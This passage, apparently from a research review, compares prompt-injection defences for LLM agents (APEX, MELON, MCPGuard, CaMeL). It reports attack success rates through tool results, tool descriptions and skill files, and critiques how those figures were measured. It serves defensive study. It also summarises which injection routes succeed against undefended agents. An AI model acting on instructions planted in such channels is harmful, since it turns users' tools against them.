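| Attack route | No defence, adaptive attack | Another defence, original and adaptive attack | APEX, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool results | 86.25% | MELON: 12.50%, then 29.50% | 0% |
| Tool descriptions | 53.85% | MCPGuard: 0.22%, then 7.91% | 0% |
| Skill files | 47.73% | Dynamic Guardian: 6.82%, then 34.09% | 0% |

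These tests are better than replaying old texts, but the defence's developers ran them, and Nasr and colleagues found that people could break scenarios that automated search could not. The test on skill files also seems to have had only 44 cases, since all its rates are multiples of 1/44. With no successful attacks in 44 cases, the true rate could be as high as 6.6% at the 95% confidence level.

In the paper, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%, which is puzzling because text in a tool result should not be able to change CaMeL's plan. The adapted version of CaMeL may have weakened the separation between the plan and tool results. The scoring may also have contributed, because the test came from Agent Security Bench, whose original version forced the attacker's tools on the agent. Until someone examines those runs, they are weak evidence that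 CaMeL itself failed.

### Requests that leave the decision to outside text

Both CaMeL and APEX have trouble with requests such as "do the tasks in this email". The user wants the agent to take instructions from the email, so no plan or contract written beforehand can specify which actions are legitimate. *APEX* acknowledges that the system can't fully express such requests.

Agents are easier to attack when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks into three groups by how much they leave the agent to decide. Against an undefended agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on tasks the user had fully specified.

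Some researchers therefore propose giving up general-purpose agents where security matters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The paper's designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. *APEX* suggests a less restrictive arrangement, in which the user decides in advance who may instruct the agent and what they may request, and approves any change to those limits. Someone who wants the email agent to "deal with my inbox" could let colleagues schedule meetings through it, and the agent would not act on instructions in a stranger's flyer.
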